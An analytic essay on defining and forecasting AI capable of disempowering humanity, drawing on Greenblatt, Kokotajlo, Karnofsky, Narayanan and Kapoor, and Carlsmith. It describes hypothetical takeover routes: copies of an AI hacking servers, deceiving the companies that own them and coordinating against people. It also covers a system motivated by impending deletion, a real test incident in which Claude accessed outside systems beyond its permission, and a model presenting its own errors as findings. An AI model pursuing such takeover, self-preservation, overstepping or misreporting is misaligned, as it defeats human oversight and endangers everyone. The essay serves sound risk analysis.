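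For theft, the two futures differ only in whether thieves take the current models' weights. In the first, the leading AI projects immediately become secure enough to protect all their future models' weights. In the second, thieves take the current weights before the projects become just as secure. Theft counts as catastrophic if takeover is significantly more likely in the second future, for example at least twice as likely.

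Both futures assume that later models are safe from theft. Otherwise, stealing a model now might seem to make little difference, because thieves would probably get its successor anyway. Comparing theft now with permanent security would also mix the danger of the current models with the danger of all the later models that such security would protect.

The test for uncontrolled models compares two futures. In one, the leading projects immediately become good enough at judging the risk of power-seeking that they never again deploy a model they would have been better off not deploying. In the other, they reach the same standard six months later. Power-seeking counts as catastrophic if the delay makes takeover at least twice as likely.

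The commenter chose good judgement about deployment rather than skill at making AI safe because a project might have no safe model that can compete with dangerous ones. It would then have to deploy a dangerous model or fall behind projects that do. A test that assumed every project could make safe and competitive models would exclude this danger.

These tests avoid the imaginary world without rivals, but they create other problems by requiring takeover to be at least twice as likely in the more dangerous future as in the safer one. A rise from 1 percent to 2 percent meets this condition, while a rise from 60 percent to 90 percent does not, although it adds thirty times as many percentage points. If the probability in the safer future is already above 50 percent, nothing can meet the condition, because double that probability would exceed 100 percent. A model could therefore stop counting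 as dangerous because the rest of the world had become more dangerous. Using the difference between the probabilities would avoid this, but someone would still have to choose how large a difference matters.

The tests also measure risk as well as capability. Poor judgement over the next six months would add little risk if the models deployed in that time were almost certain to behave well, even if they were strong enough to take over. The theft test depends on who the thief is and what they want.

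Greenblatt agreed that his own definition was problematic and made the situation hard to reason about, but he had avoided definitions like the one the commenter proposed because he found them even worse to think about. That seems fair as a complaint about forecasting. To apply either test, someone has to estimate the chance of takeover in two complete futures and compare them, and a small error in either estimate could change the answer.

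### When a few months of effort would not be enough

When the commenter asked again why existing AI didn't qualify, Greenblatt said he had missed this part of the objection and offered a new definition. Under it, AI is takeover-capable when plausible interventions on known human institutions, made within a few months, are no longer enough to prevent a plausible takeover. Past this point, alerting the world to the danger is much less useful, and governments and other institutions can no longer easily influence what happens.

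AI can meet the new definition in two ways. The first is to be able to take over by itself, whatever people do to its surroundings. Suppose a model inside OpenAI has started running copies of itself that the company doesn't control. The model is not takeover-capable if outsiders could defeat it by forcing the company to greatly improve its security. The second way is to enable a group of people to take over almost immediately, so that they can then resist any intervention.

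This definition is considerably better than the earlier one because it drops the imaginary world without rivals and refers to countermeasures that people might really take. It assumes less cooperation than prepotence does, since Critch and Krueger suppose that everyone agrees to stop a system, while Greenblatt considers only plausible interventions. AI could therefore become takeover-capable in his sense while a united humanity could still stop it. But the new wording also replaces the 25 percent figure with "plausible". Two forecasters who agreed about everything AI could do might still disagree about whether raiding a data centre was a plausible intervention.

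A follow-up question in the exchange, using China as an example, was what plausible intervention would keep China's chance of taking over below 25 percent if no other country could build powerful AI. Other countries could slow China down, but in the long run it could build its own supply chains and put factories and data centres underground. Such an intervention therefore exists only if delay counts as successful prevention or if "plausible" includes some actions with extreme downsides.

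Greenblatt replied that he intended delay to count. He was trying to describe the point at which even aggressive intervention by many parties might come too late.

Counting delay makes the definition easier to apply, because nobody has to show that an intervention would work forever, but it also makes the definition less reassuring. An AI would not yet be takeover-capable if governments could hold off a takeover for one year, even if they would certainly lose after that. Governments that could cause a new delay each year would be much safer, but the definition treats both cases alike.

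A few months might also matter more than they seem to. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt's median expectation was that once AI matched the best human experts at AI research, a year might bring four or five years' worth of progress at the current rate. At that pace, three months would bring at least a year's worth. People could begin an intervention against one generation of AI and face a newer one before they finished, so a forecaster would need to say whether the definition concerns the system that exists at the start or its successors.

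### The point of no return

Greenblatt's revised definition is close to Kokotajlo's "point of no return", the time when people lose most of their ability to reduce AI risk. Kokotajlo proposed this concept partly with career planning in mind. Someone who spends ten years preparing to work on AI safety needs to know whether they will still be able to do anything useful by then, and knowing when AI will seize power isn't enough to determine that. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making a similar point about existential risks in general, that people should focus on when they can still act rather than on when the disaster happens.

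The point of no return can arrive even if no AI system could win a contest with humanity. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, fairly weak and narrow systems spread through the economy and make a lot of money. Their abilities improve faster than methods for keeping them safe, and the profits create too much political opposition for anyone to slow the systems down or keep them out of powerful positions. People could still physically switch the systems off, but they have lost the political means to do it.

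Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that this point could easily come before AI speeds up world economic growth. Forecasters often use economic growth to define transformative AI, so they might be watching for the wrong sign. Speeding up the whole economy probably requires designing new products, building factories and competing with established firms, all of which take years. It may also require AI that costs less than human workers, whereas a political faction could get what it needed from one very capable system that cost a million dollars a day to run.

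A hostile system might win by first neutralising the people who would oppose it, since it could then gain power slowly. Kokotajlo describes an AI system that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. It is bad at handling objects but very good at science and at predicting people, and it convinces the government that some inadequate safeguards are good enough. People who understand the danger can no longer get others to listen. The point of no return has passed, even though the system is still too expensive to transform the economy and needs years to get around the remaining restrictions.

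Kokotajlo compares this to European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and in his view other peoples could do little to change which cultures would dominate the world. World economic growth did not really accelerate until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this comparison, with good reason, since most of Asia and Africa was still outside direct European rule in 1700 and most of the colonies later became independent. The conquests are good evidence that power can shift long before economic growth accelerates, but weaker evidence that there was a point of no return in 1700 or that anyone could have recognised it then.

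Taken literally, the definition also implies that people would lose their ability to reduce AI risk if they had already eliminated it, because there would be nothing left to reduce. Kokotajlo obviously means cases in which a serious danger remains, but anyone writing a forecasting question would have to specify that, as well as whose ability counts. For example, independent researchers might lose all their influence while a president who had ignored them could still order a shutdown.

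An AI system can also become capable of taking over before the point of no return. If it has no goal of taking over and doesn't resist retraining, people could still reduce the risk.

### How the definitions fill the six blanks

In the table, "open" means that the definition does not settle the matter.

| Definition | Which AI acts? | With whose help? | Against which defences? | With what chance? | Over what period? | How permanent? |
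|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepotent AI | Any system or collection of systems | Open | All living humans, in full agreement | Open ("would") | Open | Humans cannot stop or reverse the change |
| Decisive strategic advantage (Bostrom) | The holder of the advantage | Open | Those of the world at the time | Open, usually taken as very high | Open | Open, though domination may require safety from later attacks |
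| Unilateral DSA | One AI agent | No other AI agents; human help open | The world at the time, including other AI | Open ("could") | Open | Open |
| Coordination DSA | A set of AI agents that can coordinate | One another; human help open | Whatever remains if the set acts together | Open ("would succeed") | Open | Open |
| Correlation DSA | A set of AI agents acting separately | Open | People's ability to notice and correct each attempt | Open | A short or a long window | Open |
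| Takeover-capable AI, first version | An AI system, including through stronger AI it builds | Developers or a US adversary may help | No other actor has powerful AI | Over 25 percent | Open | Open |
| Theft test | Current models, once stolen | The thieves | Later models are secure | Takeover risk at least doubles, for example | Open | Open |
| Uncontrolled-model test | Models deployed before judgement improves | Open | Good judgement about deployment, six months late | Takeover risk at least doubles, for example | Six months of poorer judgement | Open |
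| Takeover-capable AI, revised | An AI system alone, or one used by a human group | A human group may use it to take over | Plausible interventions on human institutions | "Plausible" | A few months to intervene | Open, but delaying a takeover counts as preventing it |
| Point of no return | Any AI, including weak and narrow systems | People may use it or protect it | Whatever people reducing AI risk can still do | Open | Takeover may follow years later | People have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk |

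## How the capacity to take over differs from general intelligence

None of these definitions requires AI to be generally intelligent. If AI became generally intelligent and able to take over at about the same time, a forecast of AGI would serve for both. The two milestones would need separate forecasts if AI could reach either one well before the other.

### Could narrow AI take over?

AGI, read literally, includes juggling oddly shaped objects and doing the dishes in any house. A forum post, *What is your timelines for ADI (artificial disempowering intelligence)?*, points out that a system could fail at both and still understand the world well enough to take it over. The post proposes a separate milestone, artificial disempowering intelligence (ADI), with four criteria:

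1. The system treats the whole world as its environment.
2. It tries to rearrange parts of that environment to suit some task.
3. Humanity could lose control of the environment as a result, unless people intervened.
4. The system prevents people from intervening, using means available within the environment.

According to the post, the chess program Stockfish meets all of these criteria except treating the whole world as its environment. Its task is to win, and nothing a human opponent does on the board will stop it. But a chessboard has 64 squares and fixed rules, so a program can represent it completely. Most of the difficulty of building an ADI is in meeting the one criterion that Stockfish fails. An ADI also has to be pursuing something, so a system that could overpower people but sat idle would be disempowerment-capable without being an ADI.

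One imagined ADI, PoliticalBot, can predict how human institutions behave and can manipulate them by email. It has little other knowledge, and can't improve its own software or design new weapons. It gains control of institutions, uses them to make people improve it, and defeats any resistance through its understanding of human psychology.

IndustrialBot has the opposite profile. It is excellent at energy, industrial processes, weapons and controlling robots, but it doesn't understand people or even language. To be safe, it assumes that humanity is a rational opponent whose goals are the reverse of its own. It then plays the conflict like a strategy game and defeats humanity. IndustrialBot doesn't know any computer science, so it never substantially improves itself and never becomes AGI.

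One reply to the post was that these routes almost certainly contain many intermediate tasks that need AGI or something very close to it. That seems right about IndustrialBot. A chess program can assume a perfect opponent because it can list the opponent's legal moves, but nobody can list everything that eight billion people might do to a mine or a power station. If IndustrialBot assumed that people would always find the best response, it might conclude that every plan would fail. It would also have to repair machines that people had sabotaged in ways it had never encountered, and dealing with unfamiliar problems is much of what people mean by general intelligence.

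According to the reply, PoliticalBot might still have a chance, because it could exploit humanity's more general intelligence by getting people to do whatever it couldn't. But PoliticalBot may not be very narrow either, since it would need to know a good deal about money, war and news to predict how a central bank, an army and a newspaper would each respond to an email.

There is therefore only a weak case that truly narrow AI could take over, but a much better one that AI could do so before it meets a strict definition of AGI. Researchers have been surveyed about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a system could fall well short of that and still be able to run a weapons programme or break into a data centre. Whether takeover-capable AI would come before AGI thus depends heavily on how a forecaster defines AGI.

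In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger accept that superintelligence would plausibly be enough to threaten humanity's survival, but they don't start from it. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes general wisdom, and a system could be lethal without being wise. His arguments that people couldn't stop a superintelligence also seem to assume something like a rational agent pursuing goals, and Critch and Krueger would rather not depend on that assumption.

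Carlsmith doubts, for a similar reason, that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. If he had to be precise, he would choose a threshold close to the one in the surveys, but he doesn't think danger requires that much capability.

He also complains that the usual contrast between general and narrow AI confuses the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them. The difference matters when assessing danger, because a system that had never attacked a computer network, but could learn to do so expertly within a day, would look harmless in a test of its current abilities.

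### One human-level system, or 300 million

A single AI system with ordinary human abilities could not take over the world, for much the same reason that a single person couldn't. It could do only one person's work, while police forces, companies and armies would vastly outnumber it. Intelligence alone doesn't bring control even over less intelligent creatures. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. A lone human without tools or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. The most powerful human actors have been groups equipped with technology.

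One AI system can quickly become a group, because anyone with its weights and enough computers can run more copies. Karnofsky builds on this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He sets aside the possibility that AI will become far more intelligent than people, and imagines a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. He argues that enough copies of it, working together, could defeat all of humanity, by which he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

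His estimate of the number of copies needs two inputs, which he bases on a report by Ajeya Cotra that compares AI's computing needs with the human brain's. Training the system takes 10^30 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic). Running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. The computing that went into training could then run copies for a combined total of

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.

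A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to about 317 million years of running time. Whoever trained the system could use the same amount of computing to run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at 5 billion. If each copy worked around the clock at human speed, it would work more than four times as many hours as a full-time employee, so together the copies would match about 1.4 billion workers.

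The number of copies depends only on the ratio of training compute to the compute needed to run each copy. Cotra's central estimate for running a system is ten times Karnofsky's figure, which would reduce the number of copies to about 32 million if training compute stayed the same. Karnofsky says that using her central estimates throughout would give a larger number than his, so her estimate for training compute must be more than ten times his. The ratio could also be much smaller. If AI reached human level only by working through very long chains of reasoning, each copy would need more compute to run, and the number of copies would fall in proportion.

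The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. Hardware that did the training in a year could run 317 million copies. Hardware that did it in three months would be four times as fast and could run nearly 1.3 billion.

Karnofsky treats these numbers as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research ways to run AI more efficiently, both of which would increase their number. He thinks a hostile population with human-like skills, comparable in size to humanity, would threaten civilisation whatever the details of its plan.

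Karnofsky doubts that people could stop the copies by switching off their servers. The copies might recruit human allies to rent property where the copies could operate safely, or pretend to work for the company that owns their servers while working for themselves. By then, companies and armies might already have put AI systems in control of many robots and weapons because it was useful.

The argument depends much more on cooperation than on arithmetic. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* objects that it assumes the AI systems can coordinate fluidly across their whole population. Karnofsky acknowledges this assumption when he asks readers to suppose that humans, for some strange reason, keep building AI systems that join forces against them. He thinks coordination would be fairly easy because the systems could email one another, but plotting by email is also easy to discover.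 If 300 million copies couldn't conspire unnoticed, they would have no coordination DSA, and his calculation doesn't show whether they could.

*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* expresses doubt that the economy could absorb hundreds of millions of radically new workers in about a year, or that they would be useful outside the sectors suited to them. These doubts weaken the case that a machine economy would rapidly outgrow the human one. The paper still finds a takeover plausible, even without so many workers.

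Karnofsky's appendix supports that last point with a scenario in which people are cautious and use only a tiny part of the world's computers for human-level AI. One copy could break into a few servers, copy itself, find some human allies and start making money, until the allies were unknowingly or willingly running a huge number of copies. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's description of this world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One human-level system would then be dangerous if it could hack well enough to get free, and its general intelligence would matter less than the security of the servers around it. A system with the same general intelligence score could be harmless in a world with few computers or well-protected ones.

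### Does more capability bring more power?

Karnofsky expects AI systems with human abilities to be able to acquire the resources that humans have. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject that inference in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which were transformative but remained tools that people controlled.

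Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that it matters more than intelligence. Modern humans are biologically much like their distant ancestors but can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Losing control of AI would require two steps. Growing capability would have to give AI systems great power, and they would then have to use that power against human interests. People who worry about superintelligence mostly consider the first step unavoidable and work on the second, by trying to give AI good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but think people can and should prevent the growth in AI's power.

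Part of their case is that AI has less of an advantage than comparisons with chess suggest. The right comparison is between AI and people using AI. In most real work, speed of calculation doesn't limit people, and where it does, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools and keep control of the overall system. They also think some tasks involve so much chance that trained humans already perform close to the best possible level. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Existing experiments don't settle the question of persuasion, since participants were asked to do no more than something like give a £20 bonus to charity.

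Controls can limit an AI system's power without requiring it to have good aims. Computer security has long used the principle of least privilege, which gives a program or employee only the access needed for the job. A highly intelligent system that can only read one database and write one kind of report has very little power. Circuit breakers stop a system when it crosses a safety limit, and simpler, more reliable AI can oversee AI that is more capable but less trustworthy. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to choose such controls because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Among self-driving car companies, for example, the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit.

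The best reply starts from their own explanation of human power. If people became powerful by inventing and using technology, AI that is good at inventing and using technology could too. Carlsmith made this point four years before their essay, writing that non-human agents can also form groups and create technology, and that doing this better than humans is much of what would make them formidable. Comparing AI with people who are using AI also assumes that the people's AI is actually on their side. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI systems people turn to for help are working with the other AIs.

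The self-driving example doesn't cover AI that waits for a good opportunity to act. A car that hits a pedestrian is obviously faulty, so customers and regulators can punish its maker. AI that was waiting would perform well until it acted, and its maker would meanwhile gain more customers and more access. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis because, they say, it is classified and has its own dynamics, but military AI is where people would hand over the most direct kind of power.

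Still, they are right that predicting what AI will be able to do is different from predicting how much power it will have. To turn capability into power, AI would need access to computers, money, machines or people, and for now humans control most of that access. Their essay gives good reasons to think people could withhold it, but there is much less evidence that they will when withholding it means losing to a competitor.

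### A tie on one test and 17 points apart on another

Even someone interested only in capability would learn little from a single general score. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied for first in November 2026. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch gave both models tasks from its own staff's work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

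The percentages are the share of checklist items that a model's work satisfied. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round with earlier models, in which graders used the same criteria they would use to judge an employee's work. A score of 100 would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. At 65, a person still has to find and fix the mistakes, and the model isn't necessarily 65 percent of the way to doing the job, because the missing items may be the hard ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set the limit on their text so low that 22 percent of the runs could produce no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

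In October the mismatch went the other way. GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), but the two models tied at 65 percent on the work tasks. The October round had only 11 tasks, all from one organisation, so the exact size of these gaps is weak evidence. Another employer's tasks might rank the models differently, which is also a reason not to expect the index to predict performance at something as specific and unusual as a takeover.

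Breaking the index into subjects gives a similar result. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compares GPT-6 Astra with Fable 5.1 using an earlier version of the scores:

| Model | Whole index | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra's lead came with a record 170 in mathematics. The software engineering scores are probably more informative for someone worried about AI breaking into servers, and they put the models in the opposite order. The same thing happened on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields including cybersecurity, biology, chip design and AI research. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering. They chose the fields where they expect the best models to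 matter most, rather than weighting each by its share of the economy. Any overall score depends on a choice like this, and no major benchmark has chosen its fields by their usefulness for seizing power.

A model's average ability may understate its capacity to take over if it is mediocre at most things but exceptional at hacking, since being bad at graphic design, for example, would hardly hinder an attack on a data centre. The average may overstate that capacity if the model excels at short, clear problems. A takeover would be a long project with no clear instructions, against opponents trying to detect it, and a model that mistook its own errors for discoveries would be badly suited to it.

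Declaring that AGI has arrived has the same weakness. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI, defined as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done with a computer. The definition deliberately excludes dealing with the physical world and with other people, which is reasonable for a writer interested in office work, but a takeover would probably depend on both.

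### Company thresholds for the ingredients of a takeover

AI developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for particular abilities, not for takeover itself. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement. Its highest level for cyberattack covered a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Testers can try to measure this ability in a closed network.

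Anthropic's threshold for AI research illustrates how such a measure relates to takeover. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company's Responsible Scaling Policy counts the threshold as met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline pace.

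Doubling the pace of progress differs from doubling each researcher's output. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. For a doubling to count, automation, rather than more staff or computers, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase, and continuing the trend must seem likely to speed up progress further.

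On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy permits that, since a doubling counts whether the company observes it or expects it. The day before, Anthropic had said it didn't consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the filing was about where the company's research is heading, not about a single model. But Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, so outsiders can't check the forecast. METR, an independent evaluator, has separately estimated the acceleration from internal data.

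Allowing expectations is sensible because by the time benchmark results show that progress has sped up, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic has admitted that it noticed a significant past acceleration only after it had happened.

The threshold Anthropic says it has met is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which doesn't show that the company has AI that could take over or how far away such AI is. If takeover-capable AI were six years away at the old pace, a lasting doubling would bring it in three, but the company's announcement contains no estimate of how long it would have taken at the old pace. People could also double the pace by using AI as an excellent tool, without any system acting independently.

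Anthropic's planned response addresses takeover more directly than the threshold does. The filing warns that as Claude does more of the company's work, people may lose track of processes that become hard for any human to understand and control. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development and have AI search the records for threats from insiders, including "humans as well as AI systems themselves". Zinner notes that the policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

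Separate thresholds for each ability could miss the danger of several abilities combined. A model might stay just below the limits for hacking, weapons and AI research and still be able to use all three together, or it might be good at persuasion, which its developer doesn't measure. A model could also exceed the limit for biological weapons because it would help a terrorist, yet have no prospect of controlling anything. Anyone using these thresholds to forecast when AI could take over would need to say which combination of abilities is enough, and no company has published one.

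## Capability, opportunity and motive as separate conditions

If a company published a set of abilities sufficient for a takeover and its next model had them all, the model still might not take over or even try. The claim that AI could disempower humanity is about capability, while the claim that it will do so also requires that some AI system gets an opportunity, has a motive to use it, and succeeds.

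Opportunity here means access, permissions and time. Access is any channel through which a system can affect the world, such as a command line, a bank account or a person who acts on its advice. Permissions determine what the system may do there without a human approving each step. Time is how long it can keep working, including whether it can carry notes from one session to the next. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar division in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They point out that the same model can pose very different risks in an isolated test environment than in a job where it uses tools and contacts people. They also separate how much freedom people give a system from how reliably it uses that freedom, since a system that plans poorly may have broad permissions and one that plans very well may be closely supervised.

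Opportunity can change by accident while capability stays the same. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents during tests of Claude's hacking skill. The testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

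Definitions based on what AI could do "if it tried", such as Greenblatt's first one, leave out motive by design. Anyone who uses such a milestone to predict whether AI will disempower humanity also has to estimate how likely it is to try.

### When would an AI system try to take over?

Carlsmith describes what would have to be true of an AI system for it to rationally attempt a takeover. He assumes that the system chooses a plan partly because it predicts the plan will lead to takeover, and that it judges its chances of success reasonably well.

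The first requirements concern how the system acts. It must be able to search through plans, compare them and carry one out, and its behaviour in this case must come from that process. A language model might be able to plan very well and still produce most of its text without weighing consequences. The system must also be consistent enough to finish what it starts. Finally, its search must include plans for taking over. A person asked to fetch coffee doesn't consider conquering the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the idea anyway. But a system might overlook a takeover plan it would have chosen, so people could prevent some takeovers by filtering the plans a system considers.

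Two further requirements concern the system's goals. The system must aim to cause some outcome in the world, whether as a final aim or as a step towards one. Its goals must also cover a long enough period for a takeover to succeed and help achieve them, which excludes a system that only advises on one stock trade, an example Bales gives.

A system that meets all these requirements may still have good reasons not to try. Carlsmith lists five factors, which fit into a simple calculation of expected value:

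- *B* is the value the system places on its best alternative to a takeover. A high *B* means that it is satisfied with the benign option.
- *T* is the value it places on the world after a successful takeover, ignoring how it got there. A system is ambitious if *T* is high.
- *I* is its inhibition, meaning how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way to success, such as lying or killing.
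- *p* is its estimated chance of success.
- *F* is the value it places on trying and failing. The more averse it is to failure, the lower *F* is.

The system tries to take over if

*p*(*T* − *I*) + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*.

*p* describes what the system could achieve, given its abilities, its opportunity and human defences. The other four quantities describe the system's motives.

### A capable system that doesn't try, and a weak one that does

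The inequality can completely separate capability from behaviour, as the invented numbers in the table show. The contented system has interesting work and a strong aversion to harming people. The desperate system expects its developers to delete it next week, and nothing about a takeover bothers it.

| System | *p* | *T* | *I* | *F* | *B* | Value of trying | Does it try? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
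| Contented | 0.9 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 80 | 63 | No |
| Desperate | 0.05 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| Contented, weaker inhibition | 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 80 | 81 | Yes |
| Contented, weaker inhibition, fears failure | 0.9 | 100 | 10 | −100 | 80 | 71 | No |

The contented system would have a 90 percent chance of success if it attempted a takeover, but it does not try. It would not try even if success were certain, because it values a successful takeover at 70 and its present situation at 80. The desperate system has a 5 percent chance of success and tries anyway, because it has almost nothing to lose. Greenblatt's 25 percent threshold would classify the first system as takeover-capable but not the second.

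Weak systems that try could still matter if there were many of them. If twenty such systems made independent attempts, each with a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Real attempts would probably not be independent, since people would strengthen their defences after the first, and a defence that stopped one system might well stop the rest.

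The system's abilities are the same in the last two rows. Retraining that happened to weaken its inhibition would be enough to make it dangerous, and the prospect of sufficiently bad consequences if it failed would deter it again. A forecaster who tracked only capability would miss both changes.

Real systems are unlikely to fit this calculation neatly. An overconfident system would act on its own estimate of *p*, even if its real chances were poor. Carlsmith also allows that a takeover could begin with systems that want only somewhat more freedom or resources, and that seek control of the world only later, if at all.

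If AI systems could do better by trading with people than by forcing them, as Bales suggests, *B* would be high. An AI system with strange goals could sell its labour, grow rich lawfully and buy whatever it wanted. Most people live among others with different values without trying to conquer them. This is a good reason to expect many systems to prefer trade, provided people let them keep what they earn. Disempowerment could still follow, because systems that lawfully came to own nearly everything might leave humans with little influence.

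### How easy would a takeover have to be?

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments about AI risk, including much of Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, depend heavily on their usual assumption that a takeover would be very easy, with near-certain success and many possible routes. If *p* is close to 1, the value the system places on failure hardly matters. If the system has many routes, it can probably find one that avoids whatever it dislikes doing, so *I* falls towards zero. The inequality then reduces to *T* > *B*, which even a tiny preference for the world after a takeover satisfies.

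In Bostrom's example, an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Suppose the system values having a paperclip at 1 and is 99.9 percent sure that it has one. The expected value of not attempting a takeover, *B*, is then 0.999, while a takeover that removed all doubt would be worth 1. If a failed attempt would get the paperclip destroyed, the system should try only if its chance of success is above 99.9 percent, so a 1 percent risk of failure would be more than enough reason not to try.

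A system might have no motive to take over even if it could do so easily. Any takeover it could achieve might leave the world in ruins or interrupt its other goals. The fact that most possible sets of goals would favour taking over is weak evidence that a particular system's goals would. Most possible arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but factories produce working cars because people select the arrangement. Whether AI developers can select goals that well is an open empirical question.

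One objection to Carlsmith is that AI will keep improving, and if systems can eventually take over easily and by many routes, the classic argument applies to them, whatever weaker systems did before. Carlsmith partly accepts this, but thinks the weaker systems matter because they could help people prepare, for example by doing alignment research and improving computer security.

Carlsmith's point matters more than the reply for dating a milestone, because forecasters want to know when AI first crosses a threshold. If that threshold is a 25 percent chance of success, a takeover attempt is still more likely to fail than succeed, so satisfaction, inhibition and fear of failure can determine whether a system tries. The first attempt could therefore come long after the first system capable of takeover, or it could come from a system well below the threshold.

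### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 report estimates the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and it concerns systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness (APS systems). A system plans agentically if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A program that only writes a good business plan on request doesn't count. A system has strategic awareness if its model of the world represents reasonably well the effects of gaining or losing power over people and its surroundings. The Go program AlphaGo plans, but it has no strategic awareness because its model covers only the board.

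Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. All of them concern the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
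| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He doubts the second premise mainly because collections of specialised systems might do most of the work without needing strategic awareness. By late 2026, AI agents routinely ran commands, edited code and used other software with substantial access, as O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) note in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. That supports the premise, though an agent with a command line doesn't necessarily have all three APS properties.

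Carlsmith finds the third premise the hardest to judge. He expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would not seek power improperly under any circumstances. But a deployed system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets, and selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might help a good deal. The fourth premise requires people to have responded inadequately to earlier, smaller failures. A trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so Carlsmith thinks the world would be in serious trouble by then but might still recover. Nuclear accidents led several countries to cut back on nuclear power, and a frightening AI failure could provoke a similar reaction.

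Only the first premise is mainly about capability. The second is about the people who build AI, and the third is about whether they can give it acceptable motives. The fourth adds opportunity, since a system has to be in use and in a situation that prompts it to seek power. The fifth depends on both capability and human resistance, because the systems must overcome everything people do to stop them. The sixth is a judgement about value.

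Carlsmith's estimates therefore don't give the probability of AI capable of disempowering humanity. The 65 percent figure is too high because his threshold for advanced capability includes systems that pose little threat, and the 5.4 percent figure is too low because it excludes systems that could have disempowered humanity but didn't. If only APS systems could disempower humanity, his figures are compatible with any probability between the two.

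Carlsmith called the estimate unstable. When he used low and then high probabilities for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Even a moderate change would roughly double the original figure, such as raising the third and fifth premises from 40 to 56 percent each and leaving the rest alone.

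### Does multiplying premises make the answer too low?

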